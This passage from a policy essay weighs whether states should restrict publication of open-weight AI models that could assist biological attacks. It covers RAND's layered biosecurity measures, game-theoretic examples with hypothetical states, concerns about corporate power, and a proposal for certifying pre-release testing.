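A state can also make it harder to build weapons with any model's help. RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive systems. One expands screening of biological materials and their buyers. Three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, rapid response and identifying those responsible. The other two detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI and sharing warning signs.

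The measures work best together. A person might question several chatbots about one virus and order short pieces of DNA from several suppliers, and no single company would see much wrong. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which reprints RAND's main findings, explains that the combined signals could reveal a clear pattern, but only if companies and governments shared a system for collecting them. That system would receive nothing from private copies of open-weight models, although the DNA orders would still show up in it.

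If three independent barriers each stopped 80% of attempts, fewer than one in 100 attempts would get past all three. Real barriers are not fully independent. A group that can deceive a DNA supplier is probably also good at avoiding the police, and a capable model might help with both. Suppliers screen orders by comparing them with lists of known dangerous sequences. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that these lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, and that efforts to update them could fall behind.

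RAND thinks states and wealthy groups may be easier to deter than to block. Some measures will take years to put in place, and several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. For example, a group that cannot buy DNA from an American supplier can try one in another country.

Controls of this kind restrict open-weight models least, and a state can prove much of what it has done. Norland could publish its screening law and inspection records, and let foreign officials send test orders to its suppliers. The resulting certificate would not cover Fjellmark's model, so it would support a general promise to keep biological weapons out of private hands more strongly than it would support a promise about AI.

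### When one state withholds a model and another publishes

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, a closed model, with extra precautions because it might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That month DeepSeek published an updated version of R1 that did better than Opus 4 on a general capability comparison, according to Özcan and colleagues. They note that the comparison did not measure the risks Anthropic was worried about, so it does not show that R1 was equally dangerous. Still, the example shows that one developer's caution may achieve little if another publishes a similar model.

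If a state stops a company from publishing a dangerous model and a company in another country publishes an equal one six months later, the state has delayed the risk by six months. Suppose the model, once public, adds a 2% chance each year of a serious attack. Over the next five years, immediate publication adds about 10 percentage points of risk, and the delay reduces that to about 9. If governments also use the six months to tighten DNA screening, and this halves the yearly risk, the total falls to 4.5 points. But they could tighten screening just as fast without the delay, which would bring the total to 5.5. Preparation accounts for most of the benefit in this example, though the delay matters more if governments would not otherwise prepare.

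Norland may also lose customers while it waits. Suppose a state gains 6 units if only its own company publishes, gains 3 if both states' companies publish, and loses 2 if only its rival's company does. Anyone can download the model once either company publishes it, so both states suffer the same expected harm in all three cases. The table shows Norland's results for two levels of harm. Estria's results are the same with the roles reversed.

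| What the states do | Norland's commercial gain | Result if the harm to each state is 10 | Result if the harm to each state is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only Norland publishes | +6 | −4 | +1 |
| Only Estria publishes | −2 | −12 | −7 |
| Both publish | +3 | −7 | −2 |

When the harm is 10, Norland does best to copy Estria. If Estria withholds, publishing would leave Norland 4 worse off. If Estria publishes, the harm happens anyway, and Norland gains by publishing too and taking its share of the market. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because both states want to withhold but each needs to be confident that the other will. With these numbers, withholding is Norland's better choice if it thinks Estria's chance of withholding is above five in nine, or about 56%.

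A shared limit can supply that confidence if few dishonest states would sign the certificates behind it. In the earlier example, such a certificate raised confidence from 50% to 90%. One that most dishonest states would also sign raised it to only 54%, which would not be enough here.

When the harm is 5, confidence that the other state will hold back is not enough. Norland and Estria each gain by publishing, whether or not the other does, so both publish and end up at −2 instead of 0, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A shared limit works only if a state that breaks it loses more than the 1 unit it would gain, for example through lost access to the other's market. Enforcement would be easier than in older arms control in one respect, because a company cannot publish weights secretly. The states would still have to agree that the published model was above the limit, and they might not notice if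 someone passed the weights privately to a militia.

If the harm to each state is below 3, both do better by publishing, even if other countries suffer. Norland and Estria then have no selfish reason to agree on a limit, and any pressure for one would have to come from outside.

### A third state that stays outside

Suppose Norland and Estria agree to withhold, but Tavia, a third state, does not join. If a company in Tavia can publish an equal model right away, the agreement prevents none of the harm. In the case where the harm is 10, Norland and Estria would each suffer the full 10 and also lose customers to Tavia, so they would soon publish too.

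If Tavia is 18 months behind, the agreement can delay an open release by up to 18 months. The gap may shrink faster than expected, because companies in Tavia could distil the members' closed models. Norland and Estria could try to maintain the gap by restricting Tavia's access to chips, or they could offer Tavia computing power and access to hosted models if it joins. They could also agree that members may publish a model once an outsider has released an equal one. This would protect their companies from a permanent disadvantage and make the agreement easier to sign, but the least careful state would then determine what every member may publish.

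Each additional state that can publish such a model makes it less likely that all of them will withhold it. If each has a 90% chance of withholding it, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two states, 59% with five, and 35% with ten.

For now, only a few states would need to agree on a limit, because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese or American. A limit set above the level of Mistral's models could work for a while between the United States and China alone, although their talks have not produced such a limit. France would also need to join once Mistral, a French company, caught up.

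### Who loses power when weights stay private?

A limit on publication leaves the strongest models with the companies that made them. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the stakes as the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". People who run their own models can use them as they like, while customers of a closed service can do only what the company allows. If AI becomes necessary for most work, a few companies and their governments would have a great deal of power over everyone else.

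Poorer countries have more to lose than rich ones. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with AI chips on offer in 30 of them. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15%. Most other governments cannot train a leading model, but many can adapt one. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language-model projects in the index that disclosed their approach, 23 built on an existing open-weight model at least in part.

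These countries might gain less independence than they hope. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that relying uncritically on Chinese open-weight models replaces one dependency with another.

Gomes also argues that restrictions without supervised alternatives lead people to continue the activity unmonitored. American prosecutors found a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. In a 2025 survey of cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. Both examples show that people evade restrictions on technology they want. They are less relevant to weapons assistance, because anyone who runs a downloaded model at home is already unmonitored. If strong open models were unavailable, some of these people might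 move to a hosted service with filters and logs.

The argument is more persuasive when applied to developers. If a state forbids publication, its companies may still train dangerous models and share them privately with the army or favoured customers. Foreign governments could not download and test those models as they can published ones. A limit on publication would therefore need some check on companies' unpublished models, or it would hide capabilities that other states want to know about.

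The damage also depends on how much the limit covers. A ban on all strong open models would affect almost every user, while a limit on a few dangerous skills would leave most hospitals, schools and software companies with the models they want.

### A stricter rule for biology

India's chief economic adviser, writing in a personal capacity in Mint in 2026, opposed a general ban on powerful open models because it would punish honest users and strengthen the largest AI companies. But he would make an exception for biology, because nobody can patch a biological virus. He wants an international agreement on which models developers may not release, since a model released in one country is available in every other.

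The July letter's case for open models as a defence is weakest against biological attacks. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI improves attacks faster than societies can build the infrastructure to resist them. Someone can synthesise a pathogen for less than $100,000, while factories, protective equipment and disease monitoring take years to expand. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarises a RAND analysis which found that defenders' only advantage was better access to money, equipment and knowledge, and that even this was likely to erode. Managed access could preserve some of this advantage. Guerra, of RAND, cites the precedent of human genome data, which approved scientists can study but which is not available to everyone.

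Alexander thinks governments can wait before acting. Most biological terrorists have been incompetent, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks listed on Wikipedia is zero. He expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would probably frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe. He accepts that this could fail if attacks are so rare that none happens between those two points.

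The chance of a warning depends heavily on how often people attempt attacks. Suppose it takes two years for AI's effect to grow from twofold to a thousandfold. If people attempt one attack every five years on average, there is a 67% chance of no attempt in those two years. If they attempt one a year on average, the chance falls to 14%. Alexander thinks AI will increase the number of attempts, which would make a warning more likely. But a government that banned dangerous open models after a first attack could stop only later releases.

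A narrow rule would also be easier for states to agree on. Few customers choose an open model for its knowledge of how to enhance viruses, so a state would lose less business by removing that knowledge, or withholding a model that has it, than by accepting a general limit. In the case where the harm is 5, suppose a biology-only limit reduces the commercial stakes to a gain of 1 for being the only publisher, a gain of 0.5 for each state if both publish, and a loss of 0.5 if only the rival does. Norland no longer gains by breaking the agreement, because publishing alone would leave it at −4. It also needs to see only a 20% chance that Estria will withhold, because it would lose little more by withholding if Estria published anyway.

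Under a biology rule, vaccine researchers would lose some useful open models, and regulators would have to separate dangerous skills from ordinary biology. The fixed limits proposed so far do this poorly. The rule would also cover only part of the promise, because the treaties forbid help with chemical and nuclear weapons too. There are reasons to treat those weapons less strictly, since chemical weapons do not spread from person to person and nuclear weapons need materials that are hard to obtain.

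### Promising less

A government could certify only the steps it has taken to prevent its companies' models from helping with weapons, rather than promise that nobody will get such help. Norland might declare each year that a body independent of its industry ministry had tested every covered model before release, with refusals removed, and had blocked any that exceeded an agreed limit. It could also declare that it had shared its methods with other states and warned them of dangers it discovered later.

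This would combine two of the five certificates, the one on testing and a dated version of the one on capability. Other governments could check most of it by comparing the hashes, repeating the tests and sending their own experts. A single misuse years later would not make Norland's declaration false, so an honest government could sign it. Norland would also have less reason to hide a problem, because reporting one would be part of keeping the promise.

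If Norland helped write the testing standard, its promise could become a formality, because it could keep the tests easy and pass them every year while models grew more dangerous. States could reduce this risk by reviewing the limit regularly and letting outside experts propose harder tests, but a country that wanted to protect its companies would have reasons to resist.

Norland's neighbours would give up more. Norland would have kept its promise even if the small group got help from an altered copy of Fjellmark's model. The group's potential victims would then have to depend on DNA suppliers, the police and, if those failed, a vaccine.
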